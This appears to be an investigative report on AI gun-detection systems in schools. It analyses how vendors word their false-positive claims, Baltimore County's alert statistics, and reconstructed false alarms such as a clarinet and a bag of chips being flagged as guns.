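In an April 14, 2026 copy of its operations page, ZeroEyes said that human verification "ensures zero false positives". In a June 7 copy of a nearly identical page, ZeroEyes said that human verification "minimizes" them.

The two copies come from different web addresses, and both pages may have been online at the same time, so they don't show that the company withdrew its claim between those dates. ZeroEyes had also used softer language before April, for example in the December 2025 edition of its *Trusted by Design* leaflet, and did so again in May on its *Visual Firearm Detection* product page.

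| Date | ZeroEyes document | What review does about false positives |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Bid in Texas | "eliminates the potential" for sending them |
| September 7, 2025 | Operations page | "reduce or eliminate" |
| December 2025 | Leaflet | "helps to eliminate" |
| April 3, 2026 | Download page for the leaflet | "minimizing" |
| April 14, 2026 | Operations page | "ensures zero" |
| May 16, 2026 | Product page | "helps reduce" |
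| June 7, 2026 | Operations page, other address | "minimizes" |

ZeroEyes made its boldest promise eleven days after one of its mildest, which looks more like several people writing web copy than a considered change of position. Its two latest promises are both mild and date from around the time it softened its claims about speed. That timing suggests, but doesn't show, that someone decided to retract "zero". On May 13, the company still told customers in its FAQ to trust that an alert from ZeroEyes "is a real threat that requires a response".

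ZeroEyes' own publicity is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. In the High Tech High press release, published nine days after the "ensures zero" copy, the company says it recently alerted school officials to a student with a plastic water gun. Strictly, this was a false alarm, though ZeroEyes mentions only school officials as recipients. The company counts it as a success because the school bans water guns and an early warning can keep such an incident from becoming a police matter. It is unclear from the release whether the reviewer recognized a toy and forwarded the picture on purpose, or mistook it for a real gun. If a vendor counts both kinds of alert as correct, it can report zero false positives while its customers still receive pictures of toys.

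Other cases are less ambiguous. IPVM, the trade publication, has examined a ZeroEyes false alert that caused a school lockdown.

IntelliSee's reviewers can notify 911, dismiss the flag, or, for pictures like the one of the water gun, send the customer an alert marked "Potential Weapon Detected - Unclear" without calling the police. The third option avoids sending armed officers to respond to a doubtful picture, at least at first, but it leaves a principal to decide what a trained reviewer couldn't. It also makes any error rate harder to interpret, because an "unclear" alert about a toy is a false alarm by the strict definition even though the reviewer didn't misjudge the picture.

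The missing figures matter more because ZeroEyes markets human approval as a reason to trust its alerts. In its *Trusted by Design* leaflet, the company argues that the industry lacks credibility rather than technology, that nobody trusts a machine to make the final call, and that its analysts provide the missing credibility. The company writes that trust is "measured in performance" and introduces one reviewer, a former Air Force air traffic controller, but the leaflet contains no measure of how the reviewers perform. A customer who accepts the argument will give more weight to every forwarded alert, including the false ones.

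### Counts without a denominator

ZeroEyes does publish a count. In its FAQ, the company cites "over 1,000 verified dispatches of actual weapons at client sites", but in both of its spring press releases it says it has verified "over thousands of accurate firearm detections". It may count several detections of one gun separately, or the FAQ may be out of date. ZeroEyes told Undark that its count of more than 1,000 guns included fake ones, which doesn't fit well with the FAQ's phrase "actual weapons".

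Even if all 1,000 detections were real guns, the count would not give an error rate, because it leaves out false alarms and missed guns. If ZeroEyes had also forwarded 10 false alarms over the same years, its precision would be 99%. If it had forwarded 10,000, its precision would be 9%, and the statement in its FAQ would still be true. Similarly, finding 1,000 guns would be an excellent result if 1,010 people had carried one openly past the cameras, but a poor one if 5,000 had.

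Omnilert's comparable figure is vaguer. In a January 2026 copy of *AI Gun Detection*, Omnilert advertised "over 3,000 AI gun detection events in 2025" and more than 1,000 organizations supported, but it didn't define "event" there. If events are flags and all those organizations use gun detection, the software produced about three flags per organization that year, which would be remarkably few. If events are real guns, Omnilert found about three times as many in one year as ZeroEyes claims in its FAQ for its whole history. Events might also be forwarded alerts of every kind, or include tests that customers staged with guns.

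ZeroEyes comes closest to explaining why it gives no false-positive rate. Its FAQ says that false positives "vary greatly" with human activity in view of the camera. That is a fair reason not to publish a single figure for all customers, but it doesn't rule out separate figures for different kinds of site, such as false alarms per 100 cameras per month in schools, or results showing how well the company's reviewers do on a standard set of test images.

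Omnilert goes further in sharing out the responsibility. Its *Human Foundation of AI Gun Detection Systems* says false positives are better understood as a result of "system design choices and workflow ownership" than as a purely technical limitation. This is partly true, because Omnilert gives customers wide choice over who reviews their alerts. It also means that Omnilert may blame the workflow when a customer complains about false alarms.

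### The allegation about Omnilert's website

Omnilert's wording on errors is now part of a lawsuit. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software didn't detect his handgun. Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued the company on May 1, 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, his lawyers allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed the phrases "unparalleled reliability", "reliably", "saves lives" and "Prevention Suite" from its website, and added warnings that the system could produce "false alerts" and that human verification was needed to reduce them. The complaint, as quoted by NDTV, claims that Omnilert added these disclosures "for the first time" and that they confirm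 the company knew of the system's limits when it sold it.

Older copies of the site support the allegation only in part. In a copy of *Military Inspired AI Technology* from December 21, 2024, a month before the shooting, Omnilert said that its software learns to recognize phones and hand tools "to diminish possible false positives" and compares successive frames to reduce false detections. Omnilert was also selling human verification by July 2024. It had therefore acknowledged before the shooting that false positives could happen, but presented them as a problem its software was already dealing with. The December page also quoted a vice president of Evolv on the "low false positive rate". Evolv makes weapons scanners, and its claims about them led to a Federal Trade Commission order in 2024, which suggests that regulators can police this kind of advertising.

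A copy of Omnilert's main gun-detection page from April 30, 2026, the day before Henin sued, still contains all four phrases that Omnilert supposedly removed and does not mention false alerts. Omnilert's brochure *The Industry's First Visual Gun Detection Solution* still contained the phrase "unparalleled reliability" in July 2026. The lawyers may have other pages in mind, and copies of those from before and after the shooting could prove them right. Without them, the claim that Omnilert first disclosed false alerts after the shooting remains an allegation.

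The website changes may not matter much in court either. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, a trade-press analysis, treats their admissibility as a separate question. Omnilert blames the failure on the district's choice of which cameras to connect. In WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company points out that the same camera later alerted on police officers with drawn guns, which it takes as proof that the system worked.

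Omnilert's website gives buyers mixed messages about false positives. One page says they "remain possible", most often in crowded places or when something partly hides the object, but *Seamless Integration of Leading AI Gun Detection and Full-Scale Emergency Management* promises "near-zero false positives". The site gives no figure to support either claim.

### What public buyers asked for

Region 13 did not ask bidders how often their products were wrong in its 2023 call for bids, though a government can make vendors disclose this as a condition of bidding. The call covered metal detectors, fencing and bulletproof glass as well as gun-detection software, and Region 13 asked every supplier the same questions, such as how it would keep products in stock and what reputation it had with schools. ZeroEyes answered that its software alerts staff "without false alerts". ESC Region 13's *ZeroEyes,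 Inc*, the cooperative's page for the vendor, lists the resulting contract as renewed through August 31, 2026.

Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, told Vision Systems Design that it would develop metrics for evaluating ZeroEyes during a six-month pilot on about 300 cameras. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the pilot ended without an extension because, according to the agency, its old analog cameras couldn't use the software. The pilot appears to have produced no results on false alarms or response times.

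When Iowa asked bidders about performance-based terms, IntelliSee wrote that its service isn't suited to financial rewards or penalties for performance, because customers' exposure to risk varies so much. It was open to guaranteeing installation dates and to incentives tied to customer satisfaction, insurance savings or uptime (99% or more, for example). It did not offer to guarantee a maximum number of false alarms or a minimum share of test guns detected. Shootings are too rare to measure performance by, as IntelliSee implies, but false alarms are frequent enough, and a state could check for misses by staging tests with its own officers, as EUSD did.

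ZeroEyes, Omnilert and IntelliSee do not appear to have disclosed how many flags their software produces, how many of those the reviewers dismiss, how many forwarded alerts are false, or how many real guns the reviewers reject. The ACLU of South Dakota has complained that policymakers can't make good decisions about ZeroEyes or Evolv without accurate false-positive and false-negative rates. It also says Evolv refused to let IPVM buy a scanner for independent testing. ZeroEyes and IntelliSee cite a federal SAFETY Act designation, which ZeroEyes presents as recognition of an effective technology, but the designation comes with no published error rate.

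Vendors collect some of the data buyers would need. IntelliSee told Iowa that it tracks how quickly its reviewers respond, whether they follow procedure and how they handle borderline pictures. It discusses the results in bi-weekly meetings but doesn't typically share them outside its management team. Iowa awarded the company a master agreement in March 2026. According to Govly's *Gun & Incident Detection Software* (2026), the agreement runs until March 31, 2031 and lets any authorized public body in the state buy the service.

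## What alert records from real deployments show

The best official figures on how many gun-detection alerts matter come from Baltimore County. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the school district's use of Omnilert and reported in November 2025. According to Matthews, it found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification.

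### Where the figures come from

The inspector general opened the case after several complaints. The Baltimore Banner reports that complainants accused the district of running "an ineffective and inefficient artificial intelligence" and claimed the software targeted students of color. The office found no bias in the software.

The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education has only 16 staff positions, but it can subpoena witnesses and compel the production of records. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says that it normally examines records and interviews witnesses when it investigates. In the year to November 30, 2025, the office received 583 complaints, including 62 about Baltimore County on all subjects. It escalated only 15 for investigation and assigned two for an investigative audit.

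Investigators studied the image from Kenwood High School, but neither The Baltimore Banner nor Matthews says they re-examined a sample of other images. The percentages therefore probably come from logs kept by Omnilert and the district, and depend on what staff decided at the time. The district's records also had gaps. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators couldn't verify this because they received no attendance logs.

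The 96% figure needs more caution than the figure of under 1% because it appears only in Matthews' article, published a year after the report. The Baltimore Banner covered the report when it came out and gave the under-1% figure but not the 96%.

The size of the system is also uncertain. The district's count of 7,000 cameras and the inspector general's 9,500 may differ because the district connected only some of its cameras to Omnilert, or added more later. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) lists 176 schools at the rollout, while Matthews lists 165. These differences affect any rate per camera or per school, but not the two percentages.

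### Fewer than 4 flags in 10,000

If both percentages describe the same set of flags, out of every 10,000 flagged objects, Omnilert's monitoring dismissed 9,600 and forwarded 400. Fewer than 4 of those 400 required police notification.

The percentages may cover different periods, however. The figure of under 1% covers two years, but Matthews gives no dates for the 96%. The district didn't finish installing the system until spring 2024, and Omnilert may have changed its software or its threshold since then. Even if monitoring had filtered out only 90% of objects over the full two years, fewer than 10 flags in 10,000 would have required the police.

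The Baltimore Banner reported that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means fewer than 10,000, fewer than 100 required staff to notify police in two years, or less than one a week across the district.

The district's safety staff dismissed an even larger share of the alerts they saw than Omnilert's monitoring did. If the same pictures had fooled both groups, the staff would have validated most of the 400 alerts instead of fewer than 4. This is encouraging evidence for a second check, but the two groups were probably applying different standards. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends "anything that could be a firearm" for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, while the district's staff have to decide whether to call the police. Much of the difference may therefore come from the staff's stricter threshold and local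 knowledge. For example, an employee who recognizes the drama club's prop rifle can cancel the alert even if the rifle looks exactly like a real one.

ZeroEyes' published procedure has no such step at the customer's end. If its reviewers forwarded images as freely as Omnilert's, the police would get more than 100 alerts for each one that needed a police response. Few police departments would put up with that for long, so ZeroEyes' reviewers are presumably stricter. The Baltimore County figures are therefore a poor guide to ZeroEyes' error rate.

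### People or software?

It isn't clear how much of the 96% was filtered out by people rather than software. Matthews writes that Omnilert's "monitoring system" did the filtering, but also that only alerts above a set threshold go to the monitoring staff. If the software discarded low-scoring objects and the inspector general counted them in the 96%, the reviewers accounted for only part of that figure.

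The table shows three hypothetical ways to reach 96%. The last column gives the largest factor by which a reviewer's approval could raise the odds that a flagged object was a real gun, assuming reviewers forwarded every gun they saw and nearly all flagged objects were harmless.

| Discarded by software, of 10,000 | Seen by people | Forwarded by people | Share that people dismissed | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
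|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 400 | 96% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 60% | 2.5 |

If people did all the filtering, an approval multiplied the odds of a gun by at most about 25. If the software did most of it, an approval was very weak evidence of a gun. The true ratio could be higher for everyday objects such as phones, because some forwarded images showed replicas that a reviewer may have passed on deliberately. If reviewers dismissed any real guns, the ratio was lower than the table shows.

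### A police notification is not a gun

An alert can require police notification even when there is no gun. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School in Baltimore County on November 7, 2025. Officers searched the school and found no weapon. If the inspector general counted that alert, it was among the fewer than 1% that required police notification, so the share that showed a person with a gun was even lower.

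An alert can also show a real gun without requiring a call to the police, for example when it shows the gun of a police officer stationed in a school. No published figures separate such alerts from those about phones and umbrellas, so the share of alerts that showed real guns could be higher than the share that required a call.

The fewer than 1% of alerts that "required police notification" were probably those in which the district's safety staff judged the threat credible enough for a response. Police may have received many more. Ten police employees received the Kenwood alert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the district had set the system to notify both administrators and police once Omnilert approved an alert. If the district used that setting throughout, some police staff received thousands of alerts.

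By that definition, the Kenwood alert counts among the more than 99% that did not require the police, because the staff canceled it, but officers still came and handcuffed the student. The statistic measures what the staff decided. Finding out how often a false alarm brought officers to a school would require comparing the alerts with police dispatch records.

Real guns that reviewers dismissed would also be hidden in these figures. A reviewer who mistakes a pistol for a phone logs it like any other dismissal, and nobody corrects the log unless the gun turns up later. An auditor could recheck a random sample of dismissed images, but guns are so rare that even a large sample would prove little. Suppose Omnilert dismissed 100,000 flags in a year, and an auditor checked a random 3,000 of them and found no guns. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the sample size), the auditor could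 be 95% confident only that guns made up no more than about one in 1,000 dismissed flags, which would still allow for about 100 guns that year.

### "More than 99 percent" false positives

Four students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board on November 17, 2026, over the Kenwood incident. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that their suit says the inspector general found that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents 99% false positives as the inspector general's own finding.

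Matthews describes the finding more narrowly. He points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that didn't require the police was not always a mistake.

His objection is fair, but whether the students' figure is wrong depends on the definition of a false positive. If it means any alert without a real gun, replicas count and the figure is probably about right. It would be wrong only if more than 1% of the forwarded alerts showed real guns. Out of 5,000 alerts, that would be more than 50, mostly showing people such as police officers, whom nobody needed to report. If a false positive instead means an alert that nobody should have sent, the figure is too high because it includes replicas and suspicious objects, and nobody has published how many of those there were.

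The figure describes alerts that Omnilert's reviewers had already approved, so it reflects as badly on the human check as on the software. The software's record before review is worse. Fewer than 4 in 10,000 of its flags required the police, though it is set to over-report.

The district defends low precision as part of the design. Its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert so that people could look. On this view, a forwarded alert is only a request to check a picture, so it doesn't matter much if more than 99 in 100 turn up no gun.

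An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the Kenwood image "was verified and forwarded within seconds". A principal or police officer who hears that someone has verified an alert will reasonably assume that there is probably a gun. Judging by the district's record, they would be wrong almost every time. If the alert is only a request to look, Omnilert should call it that, because the word "verified" makes false alarms seem more credible than the reviewers' record justifies.

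The software's confidence score could mislead people in the same way. According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. If nine in ten alerts with that score showed a gun, and fewer than 1% of all forwarded alerts did, then at most about one forwarded alert in 90 could have scored that high. Omnilert hasn't published the distribution of its scores. Until it does, people who receive an alert would be safer treating the score as the software's ranking of how gun-like an object looks, not as the chance that it is a gun.

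### Twelve a day

Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that "in Baltimore county alone there are 12 false positives a day". The station's article gives no source for the number, but readers can check it against the inspector general's figures.

Twelve alerts a day would come to about 8,800 in two years, or about 4,300 if they occurred only on school days. Both totals fit The Baltimore Banner's "thousands". Across 165 schools, 12 a day is about one alert per school every two weeks, or one per camera roughly every 19 to 26 months, depending on which camera count is right.

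If Engel's number is correct, it must refer to forwarded alerts rather than the software's raw flags. If the software flagged 12 objects a day and monitoring filtered out 96% of them, the district would have received about 350 alerts in two years, far short of thousands. If 12 a day were left after filtering, the software flagged about 300 objects a day, or one every five minutes around the clock. One district would then create a lot of work for reviewers, if people look at most of the flags.

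Each school, though, would get alerts infrequently, and nearly all of them would be unimportant. Even if as many as 1% of alerts required the police, a principal who got one alert every two weeks would wait almost four years, on average, for one that did. By then the principal would have seen about 100 alerts that didn't require the police, and would be poorly prepared to recognize one that did.

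Engel's number also allows a rough cost estimate. At $560,000 a year, the district would pay about $5 for each flag, $130 for each forwarded alert, and at least $12,800 for each alert that required the police. That could still be good value, since one of those alerts might prevent a shooting, but the district can't tell from the number of police notifications whether any of them did.

Engel's number is harder to reconcile with Omnilert's publicity. The company advertised "over 3,000 AI gun detection events in 2025" across all its customers. Twelve forwarded alerts a day would come to about 4,400 a year from Baltimore County alone. Even if they came only on school days, the district would account for about 2,200, or up to 70% of the company's total. Either Engel's number is too high for 2025, or Omnilert's count leaves out many of the forwarded alerts its customers have to deal with.

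### Other customers

No other customer appears to have published figures as detailed as Baltimore County's. Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, seems to have released no alert counts from its ZeroEyes pilot. Officials in Seminole County, Florida, where ZeroEyes' system flagged a clarinet, declined to give figures. The Robinson district in Texas has described individual alerts but given no total.

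Officials who ask about these systems may get anecdotes instead of figures. After the Kenwood incident, Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, met the school system and the police. According to The Banner, he said both had "shared examples where the Omnilert system captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". Jones did not say how many such cases there were, so they can't be compared with the thousands of alerts. The examples may well be genuine, and a system that catches one armed intruder may be worth thousands of false alarms.

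Baltimore County's figures are public because people complained to a state office that can demand records, and the office investigated after a notorious false alarm. That makes the district an unusual source of evidence, but it affects the percentages less than it may seem, because the figure of under 1% covers two years of alerts, nearly all of them from before that false alarm. A bigger reason for caution is that other districts may use different cameras, thresholds or reviewers.

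The students' lawsuit may not lead to regular disclosure even if they win. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, recommends on its web page about the case, *Omnilert*, that districts monitor the systems' errors and publicly report both errors and outcomes. The students want a narrower court order, which would bar Baltimore County and its school system from using Omnilert or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The lawyers may obtain alert logs as evidence, but that wouldn't require the district to publish them.

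The district could publish useful figures without waiting for a court. Omnilert and the district must already hold most of the records, since the inspector general was able to calculate percentages. A monthly table could list how many objects the software flagged, how many a person looked at, how many alerts went to the district, how many its staff canceled and how often officers responded. It would also need separate counts of real guns, officers' own guns and replicas to show what the other 99% were.

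## False alarms that passed or outlived human review

The best evidence of why individual reviews go wrong comes from a few false alarms that police, state investigators and lawyers have reconstructed in detail. Baltimore County's percentages summarize thousands of reviews without giving the reasons for individual mistakes. A reviewer may mistake a harmless object for a gun, or may forward a picture they know is doubtful. If somebody later dismisses the alert, the dismissal may not reach everyone who has the picture, and one of those people may act on the picture.

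In late 2025, false alarms of this kind brought police to three schools. The shooting at Antioch High School involved a different failure, because the software flagged nothing for reviewers to check.

### A clarinet at Lawton Chiles

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes forwarded an image from a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes what followed, drawing on the police report. Police heard that a man in camouflage was in the building, holding a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway" like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms but found no such man and heard no commotion.

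Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. The boy was wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day, and he told the officer he hadn't realized how he was holding the instrument. Police took no further action.

The description got the clothes and the pose right but the object wrong. In its guide, ZeroEyes tells reviewers to judge how a person is behaving as well as what he is holding, and here everything except the object suggested a gunman. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* adds that the boy was wearing a tactical vest. A teacher would have known that it was dress-up day, but a reviewer in another state had no reason to. ZeroEyes' published procedure has no step for the school to point this out before the police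 hear about the alert.

It isn't clear what the dispatchers looked at. The Washington Post reports that they took a closer look at the image ZeroEyes had sent, while WKMG News 6 refers to a further review of the school's security cameras. If they used the same image, the reviewer missed something the dispatchers could see in it. If they used other footage, the reviewer may have correctly judged what the image showed, and the mistake was to forward it before anyone had checked another camera.

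ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error ..." He said the boy appeared to be aiming at a door and looked like "a shooter about to do something bad", so it was better to send the police than not to. The district declined to comment to the newspaper, but its superintendent told a parent that the safety system had worked as intended.

Alaimo also said that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". A lower threshold for forwarding images means more false alarms. For example, a reviewer who forwards any image with at least a 5% chance of showing a gun is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 19 in 20 of the alerts right at that threshold will be false. Many parents would accept this. But five months later, ZeroEyes told customers in its FAQ to trust that every alert is a real threat,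 which is inconsistent with such a policy.

Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Washington Post that when a computer has alerted a person to a gun and seconds may matter, "that person is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Alaimo also thinks reviewers lean this way, but the two disagree about whether it is a good thing.

Marlow's sentence, however, combines two pressures. One is the fear of missing a gun, which would make a reviewer forward doubtful pictures even if no software were involved. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. A vendor can defend forwarding a picture for fear of missing a gun, but a reviewer who simply agrees with the software adds nothing. Either pressure could explain the clarinet case, but the clarinet may also have looked so much like a rifle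 that a careful, unhurried person would have forwarded the picture too.

The school's letter to families did not mention a human reviewer. The principal wrote that an automated system had detected a student holding an instrument "as if it were a weapon", and she asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. Families could easily have concluded that the software had acted alone and that the boy had been pretending to shoot, although he had told the police he was not.

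One parent, Kylee Ciullo, took the human review as a sign that the incident was serious, telling WKMG News 6 that "a professional thought the school should go into lockdown". Her reaction shows how a machine's error gains credibility when a person approves it. She may be right that the picture was alarming, but the professional's approval was part of the mistake, so it can't also be evidence that the alarm was justified.

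The Washington Post also cites an earlier case than Lawton Chiles, in which a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown in 2023 after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person carrying a rifle. ZeroEyes promises that a person reviews every alert, so a reviewer presumably approved that one too.

### Seventeen minutes at Kenwood

On October 20, 2025, after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewer forwarded a false alarm. The district's reviewers caught it, but police still handcuffed students. Baltimore County Public Schools published most of the timeline. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported by IBTimes UK.

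| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's alert reaches the district | District |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a county police officer review the alert and cancel it | District |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct | District |
| 7:21 | Police send officers | Lawsuit (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

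Staff canceled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* gives the impression that they did so only after the police search. Omnilert and the students both say that staff took about two minutes to cancel it.

The object was a bag of Doritos belonging to Taki Allen, who was 16. Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Banner that the company's monitoring team had "verified and forwarded" the image because it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand. He blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declines to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

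The state's Inspector General for Education examined it and gave a third description. According to The Banner, the office wrote that Allen was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. It concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not the bag.

If that is right, the picture was ambiguous. Omnilert's reviewer may have forwarded it on purpose, since the company says it sends for review anything that could be a gun.

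The second check worked well. Three people looked at the alert and canceled it in about the time it takes to make a phone call. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that according to the lawsuit they reviewed camera footage, so they may have had more information than Omnilert's reviewer. One of them, a county police officer, knew there was no gun before any of his colleagues set out.

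### How the cancellation got lost

The principal received the alert as a text message, clicked a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general's office found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen could cause a user to overlook the text message canceling the alert. According to her account in the report, quoted by The Banner, she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

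The office recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees an alert in the same format. That should help, but users can also miss a separate cancellation notice in an app. Putting the cancellation on the picture itself would be safer, because anyone who opened the alert late would see "canceled" across it. It is unclear whether the video page the principal opened had such a mark.

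Even a clear mark wouldn't have helped once the picture was shared outside the system. The lawsuit alleges that the principal took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Omnilert can send cancellations only to people who received its alert, not to those who have only a screenshot.

The doubt about the picture also seems to have disappeared as the message was relayed. According to UA.News, the principal told the officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. According to the district's timeline, the police were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" by the time the first patrol car arrived. The principal, the resource officer and the precinct each passed the message on, and nobody has said publicly which of them dropped the qualification.

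The principal was not supposed to call the resource officer, but the district's spokesperson seems to have been unsure of that. The Banner reports that the spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first said the principal had followed protocol. She later corrected this and said administrators are expected to work directly with the central security office. A principal alone with a picture of a possible gun on a Monday evening could easily make the same mistake.

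The inspector general's office found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alert system and had given no individual training. The district claimed it had trained administrators in person, but UA.News reports that, according to the office, Kenwood's principal had received no Omnilert training.

More training would make a mistake like the principal's less likely, but each additional recipient is another person who could make it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and three of them canceled it, which left twelve who had a picture of an apparent gun and no authority to act on it. If the district received 5,000 alerts over two years and sent each to twelve such people, there would be 60,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. Even if each person did so only once in 10,000 alerts, there would be about six unnecessary calls. If only the three reviewers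 received the alerts, there would be no calls of this kind.

The district does have a reason to alert more people before its safety staff decide. If the Kenwood alert had shown a real gun, a principal who received it at 7:04 could have started locking doors while the safety staff were still reviewing it. Waiting for their decision would have delayed the principal by up to two minutes, which is a long time in a shooting. But fewer than 1% of the district's forwarded alerts require the police, so sending them early would rarely gain that time, and every alert would risk a repeat of the Kenwood incident. The district could also send early alerts only to principals, leaving out the ten police employees, who can't lock a school's doors.

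The district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and training executive staff and police twice a year. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It doesn't appear to have announced a shorter list of recipients.

### What the students allege

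Allen and three friends sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court in November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, several police officers and the district's head of school safety, who was one of the three people who canceled the alert. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest, false imprisonment and gross negligence. No court has ruled on any of them.

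*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the complaint's account of the stop. At least six police cruisers pulled up, and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

The complaint also alleges that Omnilert's monitoring team approved the alert, which the company's spokesperson had effectively conceded within days of the incident. The 90% confidence score that the complaint attributes to the software is harder for outsiders to confirm. A score that high might well discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software if they can see it, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether Omnilert shows it to them.

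The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, WMAR-2 News reports. If this is true, the police passed up a last chance to catch the error, though looking might not have helped. Omnilert believes most people would see a gun in the image, so an officer who had just heard about a person with a weapon could have taken it as confirmation. The officers would have learned far more from the cancellation, which Simpson writes they had not seen.

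Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, told WMAR-2 News that the principal "overrides the cancellation". That implies she knew about the cancellation, but the inspector general's office accepted that she could have missed it. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says only that she did not acknowledge the notice. The difference may affect her liability, but it matters less for the system's design, because either way one person without the authority to confirm an alert was able to revive it.

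The complaint quotes text messages in which the resource officer told the principal that the object had been a bag of chips, and she replied with laughter and thanked him "for checking". The students' lawyers present the exchange as callous. If the messages are genuine, they also suggest that she saw the police as one more check on a doubtful picture, although the district already had unarmed people to check pictures on screens.

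Engel asked why none of the other police employees who received the alert told the responding officers that it showed a bag of chips. The police and the school district have declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the incident "should not have happened" and that the company was truly sorry for the students' fear. It added that the school's staff had canceled the alert within about two minutes, that everyone who received it was notified, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". A year earlier, the company had told CBS News that the system "operated as designed".

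The reply is partly fair, because Omnilert didn't call the police and couldn't stop the principal from doing so. But it cites the district's cancellation as proof that human review matters and omits that the district received the picture only because Omnilert's own reviewer had approved it.

### Who confirmed the Parkville alert

Eighteen days after the Kenwood incident, on Friday, November 7, police searched another Baltimore County school because of an Omnilert alert. Officers arrived at Parkville High School around 5 p.m., and staff moved students to a safe area during the search. The officers found no weapon, and school activities resumed, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

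No public account names the person who confirmed the alert. Under the district's procedure, its safety staff should have validated it before notifying the police. If they did, they made a mistake at Parkville that they had avoided at Kenwood. But Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that the principal attributed the decision to the police, telling families that a county police supervisor had requested the search "out of an abundance of caution".

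Some county police employees receive Omnilert's alerts at the same time as the district, so the supervisor may have acted before the safety staff reached a decision, or despite it. The staff may also have been unable to rule out a gun and asked the police to look. The remedy would depend on what happened. Better images or more practice would help if the staff misjudged the picture, but not if the supervisor went ahead without them.

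The district held a safety update meeting for staff on November 5, two days before the search, but the meeting couldn't have helped if a police supervisor acted on an early copy of the alert.

### False alarms that stopped at the school

Some false alarms that reviewers forward cause little harm. One example was the alert about a plastic water gun at High Tech High. ZeroEyes mentions only school officials as recipients of that alert and quotes a parent who was impressed by the response.

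ZeroEyes seems to have sent the water gun picture only to the school but the clarinet picture to the police as well, so its reviewers can evidently choose whom to alert, at least at some sites. If the reviewer of the Lawton Chiles picture had any doubt about the object, the company could have phoned the school before alerting the police. Alaimo would presumably answer that nobody would delay calling the police about a man in camouflage who seems to be aiming a rifle at a door.

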